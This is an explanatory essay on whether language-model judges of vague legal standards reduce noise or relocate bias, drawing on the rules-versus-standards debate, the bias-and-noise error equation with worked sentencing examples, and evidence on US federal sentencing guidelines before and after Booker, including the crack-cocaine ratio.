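# Do language model judges of vague standards reduce noise or relocate bias?

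## Vague standards, noise and bias

Many legal and administrative decisions depend on words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "in the best interests of the child". Two careful people can apply one of these words to the same facts and disagree, so the outcome depends partly on who decides. Criminal sentencing is the classic example. Using one large language model to apply a standard to every case may make outcomes more consistent. It may also replace many people's differing errors with one error repeated in every case, and measuring consistency alone would not show whether this had happened.

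### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature fixes its conditions in advance, and an officer with a radar gun can apply it. A Montana provision of the 1990s, which the state's supreme court struck down in 1998, was a standard. It required only that drivers be "reasonable" and "prudent", so somebody had to decide after the drive whether 80 on that road in that weather was too fast.

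Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to create, while standards take more work to use, both for the person wondering what is allowed and for the official who judges the act later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. But rules fit some cases poorly. For example, a speed limit of 45 forbids driving safely at 50 on an empty road and permits driving recklessly at 40 in fog.

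Drafters sometimes want a law to be vague. Loose wording can let the law cover technology that nobody foresaw, and it can let politicians who agree on a goal put off arguing about the details. But vagueness harms citizens who cannot tell what the law requires and anyone against whom officials enforce it selectively.

The best-known example of legal wording that fails to settle every case comes from Hart (1958). *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle cases in the penumbra, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". In Hart's account, whether such a decision is sound depends on some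 idea of what the law ought to be.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet excluding it seems silly. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the clearest rule without asking what it is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, disagrees and gives the example of a driver who arrives in a pickup truck with family and picnic, reads the sign banning vehicles, and turns around. Language settles many cases, most of which never reach a court.

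Later writers added an ambulance to the puzzle, and Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, lists it among the many variations. Horn (1995), in *Vehicles of Meaning*, asks whether an ordinance banning "all vehicles" from a park would exempt an ambulance, and whether the exemption would come from the word "all" or the word "vehicle". According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the exemption comes from the social practice of giving and following instructions, not from either word, because an emergency excuses a person from nearly any instruction, even an order to buy soup meat. On this view, a judge who knows English perfectly could still decide the ambulance case wrongly.

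This is usually called open texture, though the term originally had a narrower meaning. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined it for the possibility that even a precise word becomes vague when something unforeseen happens, such as a goldfinch passing every known test for goldfinches and then exploding. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used it as a synonym for vagueness. In this looser sense, which has stuck, an open-textured or vague standard is a norm whose wording does not settle every case, so applying it takes judgment. Some standards, such as "unreasonable" searches, the "best interests" of a child and "reasonable" driving, have hardly any core, and Schauer describes them as penumbra all the way through. Without earlier court decisions, their wording may supply no clear instance.

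David Turner built an online game that gives players the park rule, some instructions for reading it and a short series of cases. Many players called the answers obvious. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, obtained the data and found that 36,902 people had produced 9,432 different sets of answers. The most popular set was chosen by 11.7% of players. The next two, at 8.5% and 6.5%, were close to it and differed only over a broken-down tank in a war memorial. The players were self-selected and most came from a single technology forum, which should have made agreement easier. But matching on a whole set of answers is a strict test. If nine people in ten gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, independently, only about 12% would match the majority on all twenty. The game is better evidence that people overestimate how widely others share their reading than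 that they disagree wildly about any one case.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use this kind of disagreement to measure how vague a text is. A group of raters judges whether a policy permits each case in a set. If x is the share of "permitted" verdicts on a case, its disagreement score is 4x(1 − x). With thirty raters, a 15–15 split scores 1, a 27–3 split scores 0.36 and a unanimous verdict scores 0. The policy's score is the average over all the cases. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, but the score is meaningful only relative to the chosen cases and raters.

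### How a model judge works

Dong and colleagues' raters can be people or language models. A model judge is a language model used as a rater, which is given a case, a standard and instructions and asked for a verdict, score or preference. Human judges include underwriters, content moderators and players of Turner's game, as well as judges in court.

The model's input is a block of text called the prompt. It contains the wording of the standard, the facts of the case, the question and the form the answer should take. It may also include a role to play, definitions or worked examples. The model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely fragment; at 1, it picks fragments in proportion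 to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. An ordinary program then extracts the verdict from the model's answer.

Dong and colleagues prompt the model with a stakeholder's identity, such as a university administrator or a student activist, and a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns, which the model wrote in an earlier step. The prompt then asks both "does the policy permit this?" and "does the policy prohibit this?" to catch cases that the policy does not address. For example, if the policy is "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material, a rater may well answer no to both questions, which the program records as half a "permitted" verdict. The researchers used a light model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperature 1. They added the paragraph of values because the verdicts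 were too similar in early trials, when the prompt gave only an identity.

Model judges come in three common formats. In scoring, the prompt contains one item and the model returns a number or a yes or no. For example, the prompt might ask how reasonable a driver's conduct was, from 1 to 7. This format doesn't define what a 5 means, and a model can score a text on its surface features. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, and others that sounded loose but did not divide them. A model's direct scores did not distinguish the two kinds, but the disagreement measure did.

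In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two items and the model picks one, such as the driver who took more care. This method needs no scale, but it only ranks the items, and the more careful of two drivers may still have been negligent. The order of the items in the prompt is also arbitrary and, like the wording, can change the verdict.

Grading against a rubric breaks the standard into separate criteria, such as whether the driver slowed down before the crossing and whether the headlights were on. The model marks each criterion and a program adds up the points. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal in which a model scored prediction-market contracts against a hand-built rubric for clarity. The scores predicted which contracts later ended in dispute with an AUC of about 0.75, meaning that they correctly ranked a disputed contract against an undisputed one about three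 times in four. In Kaplow's terms, a rubric turns part of a standard into a rule, because its author supplies some of the content before a case arises. If the rubric's author gives headlights too many points, that choice affects every driver's grade.

### The error equation

The vocabulary for the errors of judges, human or not, comes from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments that ought to be the same. Bias is the average distance of judgments from a reference answer, in a consistent direction. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is the average of error and noise is its variability. The book illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting arcade, as does their *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A biased team's shots land close together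 but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots are scattered.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who apply the book to cancer radiotherapy, state its central equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each judge's error is b + n, where b is the group's average error, or bias, and n is that judge's departure from the average. The squared error is b² + 2bn + n². Averaged over the group, the middle term vanishes because the departures sum to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the average squared departure, which is noise².

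Suppose three human judges sentence the same offender to 2, 4 and 9 years, and the reference answer is 4 years. The average sentence is 5 years, so the bias is 1 year. The sentences differ from the average by −3, −1 and 4 years, and the average of the squared differences, 8.67, is noise². Mean squared error is bias² plus noise², or 1 + 8.67 = 9.67, so noise accounts for about 90% of it. Squaring and averaging the errors themselves (−2, 0 and 5) also gives 9.67.

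If a single judge who always gives the same answer replaces the three people, noise is zero and only bias is left. A judge who always says 5 has a squared error of 1, a large improvement. One who always says 8 has a squared error of 16, which is worse than the three people together. The single judge is better as long as its bias is below about 3.1 years, the square root of 9.67. Even a quite biased judge can meet this condition. One who gave this offender 1 year would meet it, with a bias three times that of the human average.

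The bar also depends on squaring the errors, a convention that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Squaring makes one error of 4 years count as much as four errors of 2 years. Without it, the three judges are off by 2.33 years on average, and a single judge would have to be off by less than that to improve on them. The equation also treats a prison sentence that is five years too long as equally bad as one that is five years too short, which not everyone would accept.

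With more than one case, noise splits further. Wahid and colleagues give the formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others across the board. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of judges who differ in their average severity towards bank robbers. Pattern noise arises because judges weigh particular cases differently. To see both, add a second offender to the example:

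| | First offender | Second offender | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Judge B | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Judge C | 9 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Average | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Judge C is harsher overall. The judges' averages differ from 5 by −1, −1 and 2, so level noise², the average of the squares of these differences, is 2. But overall severity does not explain why Judge A is so much tougher on the second offender while Judge C is tougher on the first. Total noise² is 8.67 for the first offender and 0.67 for the second, an average of 4.67. Subtracting level noise² leaves 2.67, which is pattern noise².

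Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which is the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case from one day to the next. According to the book, mood, tiredness and even the weather can cause it. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes the book's explanation that occasion noise is hard to measure in people because they recognise a case they have seen before and repeat their earlier answer. Measuring it in a model is easy, since anyone can submit the identical case in a thousand separate sessions and no memory carries over.

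If one model with one prompt decides every case, no second judge can be harsher or see the case differently. This removes level noise and the part of pattern noise that comes from differences between judges, though occasion noise may remain. The model still has an average severity and odd reactions to particular kinds of case, but these are now the same for everybody, so they no longer count as noise.

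### When noise turns into bias

Relocation of bias is a change that makes judgments more uniform by turning scattered error into a fixed error in one direction. In the equation, noise² falls and squared bias rises. How much of the apparent gain is real depends on the size of the rise. Here are some replacements for the three judges in the case of the first offender:

| Who decides | Bias | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
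|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, as cases come | +1 | 1 | 8.67 | 9.67 |
| One judge who always says 5 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One judge who always says 1 | −3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One judge who always says 8 | +4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| One of the three, drawn once by lot | −2, 0 or +5 | 9.67 (expected) | 0 | 9.67 (expected) |

The judge who says 5 removes noise and adds no bias. With the judge who says 1, squared noise falls by 8.67 but squared bias rises by 8, so almost all of the error removed from noise reappears as bias, and total squared error falls by 0.67.

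The last row shows pure relocation. One of the three judges, drawn once at random, decides every such case from then on. Like cases now get like sentences, and an audit for noise would find none. But the expected squared error is unchanged, because the chosen judge's fixed error is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 5.

A single judge gets the full benefit of consistency if it reproduces the average of many people's judgments, as the judge who says 5 does. If it resembles one person picked at random from the crowd, it gets no benefit on average. Much of the argument over model judges depends on which of these a given model is closer to, and we can't tell that from its consistency.

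The same arithmetic applies to arbitrary influences. Suppose that putting the prosecution's account first in the file adds 2 years to a prison sentence, and putting the defence's first subtracts 2. If a clerk orders the accounts at random, the average sentence doesn't change, but noise² grows by 2², or 4. If the prosecution's account always comes first, the order adds no noise, but it gives an otherwise unbiased judge a bias of 2, or a squared bias of 4. In general, for an otherwise unbiased judge, an influence of size d adds d² to noise² if its direction is random and d² to squared bias if its direction is fixed.

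For a fixed influence, though, the equality is exact only if there is no other bias. If a judge already leans 1 year towards severity, hearing the prosecution first makes the judge 3 years too severe and raises squared bias from 1 to 9. Hearing the defence first makes the same judge 1 year too lenient, so squared bias stays at 1. The two increases, 8 and 0, average 4, which is d². The equality therefore holds on average for someone who fixes the order without knowing which way the judge already leans.

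Noise and bias differ in practice even when they produce the same total error. Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise but not any bias they share. A consistent bias is also predictable. Kahneman and colleagues would bet on the biased team's next shot landing where its earlier ones did. Someone who knows where the target is can therefore correct the bias, and a litigant who has spotted the pattern can exploit it.

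Averaging can also hide a fixed error. Suppose Judge A decides both cases in the earlier table, giving sentences of 2 and 6 years, and the reference answer is 4 years for each offender. The errors cancel, so the average bias is zero, even though the first kind of offender always gets two years too few and the second kind always gets two years too many. Measuring bias separately for each kind of case is the only way to detect this relocated error.

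Legislatures have long knowingly accepted some relocation of bias. Fuller's second example, after the truck, was a rule against sleeping in a railway station, aimed at people who might try to live there. The rule also applies to every tired passenger who nods off waiting for a late train. Schauer defends tolerating such results because the alternative is to let officials rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. This defence works best when people can read the rule beforehand and argue about it. A model judge's leanings are not written down in that way unless somebody has looked for them.

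### The missing reference answer

Every figure for bias so far depends on the stipulation that 4 years was right. In radiotherapy, a similar stipulation would concern a physical fact. Wahid and colleagues discuss doctors who outline a tumour differently on the same scan, but the tumour has a real edge, whereas reasonable care has no such boundary to find.

As Hai-Jew reports, *Noise* concedes that its error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error presupposes a true value. Measuring noise, however, requires only several judgments of the same problem. The sentences of 2, 4 and 9 years have a noise² of 8.67 whatever the right sentence was.

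This creates a practical hazard, because an agency that brings in a model judge can show within days that variation has dropped, but may not know for years what happened to bias, or may never ask. According to the book, some strategies for reducing noise may produce systematic bias, and Wahid and colleagues have a similar worry about doctors who rely too heavily on AI.

Measuring bias under a vague standard therefore requires choosing a reference answer. It could be the median verdict in a survey of the public, the view of an expert panel, or the outcome a higher court has held legally correct. These can differ. Suppose the survey median for the first offender is 4 years, a panel of experienced judges says 5 and an appeal court would impose 7. A model that always answers 5 is then a year too harsh by the survey, exactly right by the panel and two years too lenient by the appeal court.

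In a norm's core cases, the choice of correct answer hardly matters, since everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. In the penumbra of borderline cases, if Hart is right, that choice involves a view of what the law ought to be, so people who disagree about what it ought to be will also disagree about whether a model judge is biased. The claim that a model is too harsh on careless drivers has no definite meaning until the person making it specifies which answer the model should have given and who chose that answer.

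## How sentencing guidelines changed the spread of sentences

Until November 1987, a federal judge in the United States could consider almost any information about an offender and impose any sentence within very wide statutory limits, without having to explain it. Congress then replaced most of that freedom with detailed guidelines, and in 2005 the Supreme Court restored much of it. Researchers have measured the spread of sentences before and after both changes.

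### Fifty judges and the same files

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, made the classic complaint about the old system in his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, calling judges' power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable". In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) recall one of the book's examples, in which some judges gave draft evaders the maximum sentence and others gave almost no prison time to people who had broken the law on principle. Frankel thought it beside the point which judges were right. The complaint was about noise, so it didn't depend on knowing the correct sentence.

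In 1974 Frankel and other judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tested the complaint on themselves. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent 50 judges the same files, five a week for six weeks. Each file was a presentence report, which is the probation office's account of the crime and the offender. Twenty of the reports came from real cases that represented the circuit's normal work, with names and dates changed. Here are the sentences in four of them:

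| | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Case 2 | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Case 4 | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Case 7 | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year's probation |

The disagreement was widespread, rather than due to a few eccentric judges. Of the 45 usable sentences in Case 1, twelve were for 15 years or more and twelve were no harsher than 8 years and a $20,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison.

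Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so pattern noise far outweighed level noise. *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) describes a later survey with a similar result. In it, Brian Forst and Charles Wellford gave hypothetical cases to 264 federal judges. The judges' overall severity explained 21% of the variance in prison terms, and their differing reactions to particular offences and offenders explained more.

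The experiment probably overstated the problem. Judges may take less care with a file in a study than with a defendant in court. Prison terms also meant less than they appeared to, because a parole board decided when most prisoners left. The sentences in Case 1 ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the earliest possible parole dates ranged from 1 year to 6⅔ years. Some of the judges may have differed only in how much of a sentence they expected an offender to serve.

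### A grid of 258 boxes

The liberal Edward Kennedy and the conservative Strom Thurmond sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 in the Senate. Liberals and conservatives both objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives also objected to lenient judges. The Act abolished parole for people sentenced under the new system and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines.

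The Guidelines centre on a table of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history, which makes 258 boxes. The judge adjusts the offence level up or down for facts such as the amount of money or drugs, injuries to victims and the offender's role. The box where the offence level meets the criminal history gives a range of months. By statute, the top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is larger.

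Suppose someone robs a bank of a small sum without a weapon, hurts nobody and promptly pleads guilty. In recent editions of the Guidelines, robbery starts at level 20. Taking a bank's money adds 2 levels and accepting responsibility subtracts 3, which leaves 19. For an offender with little or no criminal record, the range at level 19 is 30 to 37 months. An offender in the worst criminal history category would get 63 to 78 months for the same robbery. Under the bank robbery statute alone, a judge could have chosen any sentence up to 20 years.

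A judge could go below the range if the offender had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence. A judge could also go above or below it in an unusual case that the Commission had not adequately considered, but had to give reasons that an appeal court could review. By the mid-1990s, judges were departing from the range for cooperation in nearly 20% of cases and for unusual circumstances in another 10% to 12%. So the Guidelines turned most of a standard into a rule, but close to a third of sentences still fell outside the range.

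### Disparity and disproportionality

Before measuring the guidelines' effect, Anderson and colleagues separated variation caused by who decides, which they call disparity, from variation between cases. If one offender went through the system many times, each time with a different combination of police officer, prosecutor, probation officer and judge, the disparity would be the spread of the resulting sentences.

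Proportionality is variation that relevant differences between cases justify, such as a longer sentence for a more harmful crime, and disproportionality is variation that they do not justify, whoever decides. The Guidelines set much longer sentences for crack than for powder cocaine. Whether that difference is proportional depends on whether the type of cocaine ought to matter, but it is not disparity, because every judge had to apply the same distinction.

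Disparity is therefore noise between decision-makers, while disproportionality can be a fixed error they all share, like the error of the imaginary judge who always said 8 years.

In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission published an evaluation that matched offenders sentenced before and after the Guidelines on facts such as drug quantity, injury and criminal record. It found much less variation afterwards. Among unarmed bank robbers with prior convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell from 138 months to 26. But the Guidelines used these same facts to set sentences. If a judge in 1985 gave two such robbers different sentences because one had better prospects of rehabilitation, the Commission's method counted the difference as disparity. Anderson and colleagues thought the result confirmed only that sentences had moved closer to what the Guidelines prescribed.

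### Judges drawn by lot

Random assignment avoids this problem. Many federal courthouses assign each new case to a judge at random, so over many cases each judge gets roughly the same mix of crimes and offenders. Large differences between the judges' average sentences must then come from the judges, and researchers don't have to decide which offenders are alike.

Anderson and colleagues started with more than 285,000 cases from July 1981 to December 1993. They kept 77,201 from 26 offices where the mix of offences before each judge was consistent with random assignment. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero because clerks assign cases to judges before the outcomes are known.

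Comparing the raw averages would have exaggerated the disparity. Even two identical judges will have different averages after 80 cases each, since one of them will happen to get more serious crimes. When the researchers simulated identical judges for 1986–87, their raw measure of spread still came to 0.122, against 0.154 in the real data. They therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates how far the judges' underlying averages differ once the luck of the draw is taken out. It yields a Gini coefficient, G:

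G = expected difference between two judges' averages ÷ (2 × overall average sentence)

Doubling G gives the expected gap between two judges as a share of the average sentence. In 1986–87 G was 0.085, so the gap was 17% of an average sentence of 29 months, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 G was 0.054, so the gap was about 11% of an average that had risen to 35 months, or 3.9 months. The fall in G was about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

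It is less certain that the Guidelines caused the fall. Most of the fall came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, yet only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 led to sentencing under the Guidelines. The Guidelines covered only crimes committed after October 1987, and many judges held them unconstitutional until the Supreme Court upheld them in January 1989. Congress had also created mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986. These also reduce differences between judges, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that they contributed substantially to the fall. In their most cautious comparison, which follows the same judges and leaves out 1988, G falls only from 0.083 to 0.067, which could be chance.

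The study also covers only the sentences judges announced, not the time people served, which parole had affected before the Guidelines but not after. Anderson and colleagues did not measure disparity among prosecutors, police or probation officers, whose choices mattered more once judges had less room to offset them. Comparing judges' averages also mostly misses pattern noise, because a judge's harshness in fraud cases and leniency in drug cases can cancel out in the average.

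### A smaller share of longer sentences

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Commission, also used random assignment, but compared sentences from 1984–85 with those from 1994–95, when the Guidelines were fully in force. They calculated the share of the variance in sentences that came from the judge, then multiplied it by the total variance and took the square root to express it in months. One analysis covered the nine cities that had at least three of the same judges in both periods. A second covered 41 cities, whether or not the judges were the same.

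| | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, nine cities | 2.32% (7.87 months) | 1.24% (7.61 months) |
| Judge, 41 cities | 2.40% (8.89 months) | 1.64% (9.69 months) |
| Judge's reaction to type of offence, nine cities | 5.15% (11.73 months) | 6.94% (18.00 months) |
| Judge's reaction to type of offence, 41 cities | 6.04% (14.07 months) | 4.80% (16.58 months) |
| City, nine cities | 1.03% (5.24 months) | 3.59% (12.94 months) |
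| City, 41 cities | 1.81% (7.70 months) | 5.64% (17.97 months) |

In the nine cities, the judge's share of the variation in sentences fell by almost half, but the judge's effect in months hardly changed because sentences had become longer and more varied. Their standard deviation, calculated from the table, rose from about 52 months to about 68.

Shares are useful for measuring how much of what determines a sentence is the chance assignment of a judge. But noise² in the error equation is an absolute quantity, and so is the time a prisoner serves. In absolute terms, the squared judge effect, which is roughly level noise², fell by about 7% in the nine cities and rose by about 19% in the 41. Judges' differing reactions to types of offence, which are part of pattern noise, grew in both analyses when measured in months.

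Hofer and colleagues call the differences between judges' averages the "tip of the iceberg" because disagreement over individual cases is larger. They still regard the result as a modest but uneven success for the Guidelines. The judge's share of the variance fell from 7.47% to 4.55% in drug cases, but rose from 5.89% to 10.36% in immigration cases and from 15.80% to 18.88% in robbery cases.

Whether disparity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. In an earlier study, the economist Joel Waldfogel calculated how many months each judge's average sentence was from the court's average. Between 1984–87 and 1988–90, this distance grew from 4.2 to 9.9 months in Connecticut and from 5.8 to 10.4 in Manhattan, and barely changed in San Francisco. Hofer and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison with their own data, but when they used shares of variance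 instead, disparity fell in all three places.

### After *Booker*

In January 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the binding Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised sentences. The Court made the Guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range but no longer had to follow it. Two decisions in December 2007 gave judges more discretion. *Gall* stopped appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and *Kimbrough* let judges reject the range if they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

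The rulings came close to reversing the 1987 change. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, summarises an early study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in the Boston courthouse, which found that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the difference between lenient and harsh judges averaged more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as they had before *Booker*, in roughly 16% of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53%.

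Ten judges in one city are a small sample, so Yang assembled national data. The 2013 draft links over 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who sentenced them. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. In the published version, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang (2014) again found that disparity between judges had doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the Guidelines than those who had worked under them when they were binding.

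These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they can be roughly converted. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges is about 1.13 standard deviations. Yang's estimates then correspond to a gap of 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after the 2007 decisions. Anderson and colleagues estimated 4.9 months just before the Guidelines and 3.9 months in their early years. The samples and methods differ, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they suggest that the gap in months ended up at least as large as it had been in 1987.

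The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) studied judges in 30 cities over almost 13 years, covering almost 150,000 cases according to Lee in Law360. For each judge, the Commission calculated the average percentage by which sentences differed from the bottom of the guideline range, and compared it with the city's average. The spread is the gap, in percentage points, between a city's harshest and most lenient judges.

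| Period | Average spread, 30 cities | Average standard deviation, 27 cities |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| October 2011 to September 2017 | 27.6 | 8.3 |

From the first period to the last, the spread grew in 25 of the 30 cities, though more slowly after 2011. The standard deviation rose too, which is stronger evidence because it uses every judge in a city, while the spread depends on only the two most extreme. The Commission's figures start on the day of *Booker*, so they show how disparity grew under advisory Guidelines but can't be used to measure how much lower it had been under binding ones. The evidence for that comparison comes from Yang and Scott.

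### Did the Guidelines fail?

The law professor Albert Alschuler argues in *Disparity* (2005) that the Guidelines failed in their main purpose of reducing disparity and probably increased it. He argues partly from principle that measuring disparity requires a view of which offenders are alike, and that the Guidelines often treated like offenders differently. The rest of his argument is about the numbers above, and the later data allow a test of some of that part.

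Alschuler points out that the fall from 7.87 to 7.61 months in the nine cities amounts to about a week per offender, and that the 41-city figure rose by about three weeks. This is correct and a fair reply to the Commission, which advertised the result as a reduction of a third to a half. But this measure is the least favourable to the guidelines of those available. Anderson and colleagues found that the expected gap between two judges fell by a month, even though sentences had grown longer.

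Alschuler also attributes most or all of the reduction to mandatory minimums, because the largest falls in Hofer and colleagues' data were in drug and firearms cases, where the minimums applied. The data fit this only loosely, because the judge's share of the variance fell by 4.08 percentage points for firearms and 2.92 for drugs, but also by 2.55 for larceny, where minimums were not the explanation. Some of the firearms and larceny estimates were not statistically significant. A study by Abigail Payne fits Alschuler's explanation better, because it found no reduction in two of three districts for property crimes, which had no mandatory minimums.

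*Booker* provides a stronger test, though Alschuler, writing in October 2005, could not have known the result. The ruling left mandatory minimums in force and loosened only the Guidelines. If the minimums had produced nearly all the earlier consistency between judges, disparity should have changed little after the ruling, but it doubled. The test isn't perfect. Yang found that prosecutors appeared to apply minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case, and this probably added to the disparity. Congress had also restricted departures in 2003, so judges had unusually little freedom just before *Booker*. Still, the doubling is hard to explain unless the binding Guidelines had been keeping judges' sentences closer together.

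The objection about parole is stronger. Before 1987, parole authorities used their own guidelines, a grid of offence seriousness and criminal record, to even out the time that prisoners served. Hofer and colleagues confirm that judges then had less influence over time served than over the sentences they announced. In its 1991 evaluation, the Commission estimated time served for eight matched groups. Variation fell in all eight, but the fall was statistically significant in only three. Each group had only 13 to 81 offenders, so the evaluation could have missed a real improvement, but the evidence doesn't establish one. Hofer and colleagues reply that keeping time served as uniform as before, while making announced sentences reflect it, is a success in itself. That is a reasonable defence of the reform, but it doesn't show that the Guidelines made punishment less dependent on the judge.

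Alschuler's last major criticism is that geography came to matter more. In the nine cities, the effect of the city rose from 5.24 to 12.94 months, an increase much larger than the drop in the effect of the judge. Because crimes are not randomly assigned to cities, some of this increase may reflect changes in the cases that each city's prosecutors brought, especially drug cases, where the increase was concentrated. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020) found that differences between districts also grew after *Booker*, when the Guidelines were no longer binding.

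## The contested choices that the guidelines fixed in place

Judges who follow the same table give similar sentences to offenders in the same box, so if the table groups offenders wrongly, every judge who follows it repeats the error. Congress and the first members of the Sentencing Commission decided in the 1980s which offenders to group together, and critics disputed several of those decisions from the start.

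### Average past sentences

The Sentencing Reform Act named several purposes of punishment, including just deserts, deterrence and rehabilitation, but did not rank them. The commissioners couldn't agree on a ranking either, so they started from what judges had been doing. Their staff analysed about 10,000 presentence reports to estimate how long people convicted of each crime had typically spent in prison and which facts had lengthened the term. Stephen Breyer, an appeals judge who served on the first Commission and later joined the Supreme Court, defended this as a compromise that people with opposing theories of punishment could accept.

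An average of past sentences keeps any bias that the judges shared. The commissioners thought courts had shown such a bias by giving probation to too many people convicted of fraud, embezzlement, tax evasion and insider trading, so they wrote guidelines that called for at least a short prison term in many of these cases. For drug crimes, they based the table on drug weights that Congress had chosen in 1986 instead of past averages. Past practice therefore explains much less of the Guidelines than the Commission's general account of its method suggests.

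### The weight of cocaine

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set a minimum sentence of five years for dealing in 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack, and ten years for 5 kilograms of powder or 50 grams of crack. Congress passed the law months after Len Bias, a college basketball star, died from cocaine. Supporters believed crack was more addictive than powder, caused more violence and was cheap enough to attract young people. The law set the 100-to-1 ratio only at those two thresholds, and the Commission extended it to the whole drug table.

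Suppose the police catch a first offender with 50 grams of cocaine for sale. If no other adjustment applies, the range depends on the form of the drug and the year:

| Rules in force | 50 g of powder | 50 g of crack | Crack minimum ÷ powder minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2007 | 21–27 months | 121–151 months | 5.8 |
| From November 2007 | 21–27 months | 120–121 months | 5.7 |
| After the 2010 reform | 21–27 months | 63–78 months | 3.0 |
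| Since November 2014 | 15–21 months | 60–63 months | 4.0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the crack range starts at the mandatory minimum, which some low-level offenders can escape. Prison terms differed by a factor of about 6 rather than 100 because multiplying the weight by 100 raised the offence level from 16 to 32.

The original Guidelines gave a dealer with 5 kilograms of powder cocaine the same sentencing range as someone with 50 grams of crack, so they treated a wholesaler and a street seller as alike. They also separated people whom others might consider alike. A supplier who sold 50 grams of powder faced 21 months, while a customer who cooked it with baking soda and water into 50 grams of crack for resale faced 121 months.

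In 2000 about 85% of people sentenced for federal crack offences were Black, compared with about 31% for powder. The Commission had already tried to end the ratio in 1995, when it proposed the same penalties for equal weights of crack and powder. Congress blocked the amendment, which it had never done before. The Commission asked for a lower ratio again in 1997, 2002 and 2007. Some people defended the ratio out of concern for Black victims of crime. The law professor Randall Kennedy noted that 11 of the 21 Black members of the House had voted for the 1986 law, and argued that harsh penalties could protect law-abiding residents of neighbourhoods that crack was devastating.

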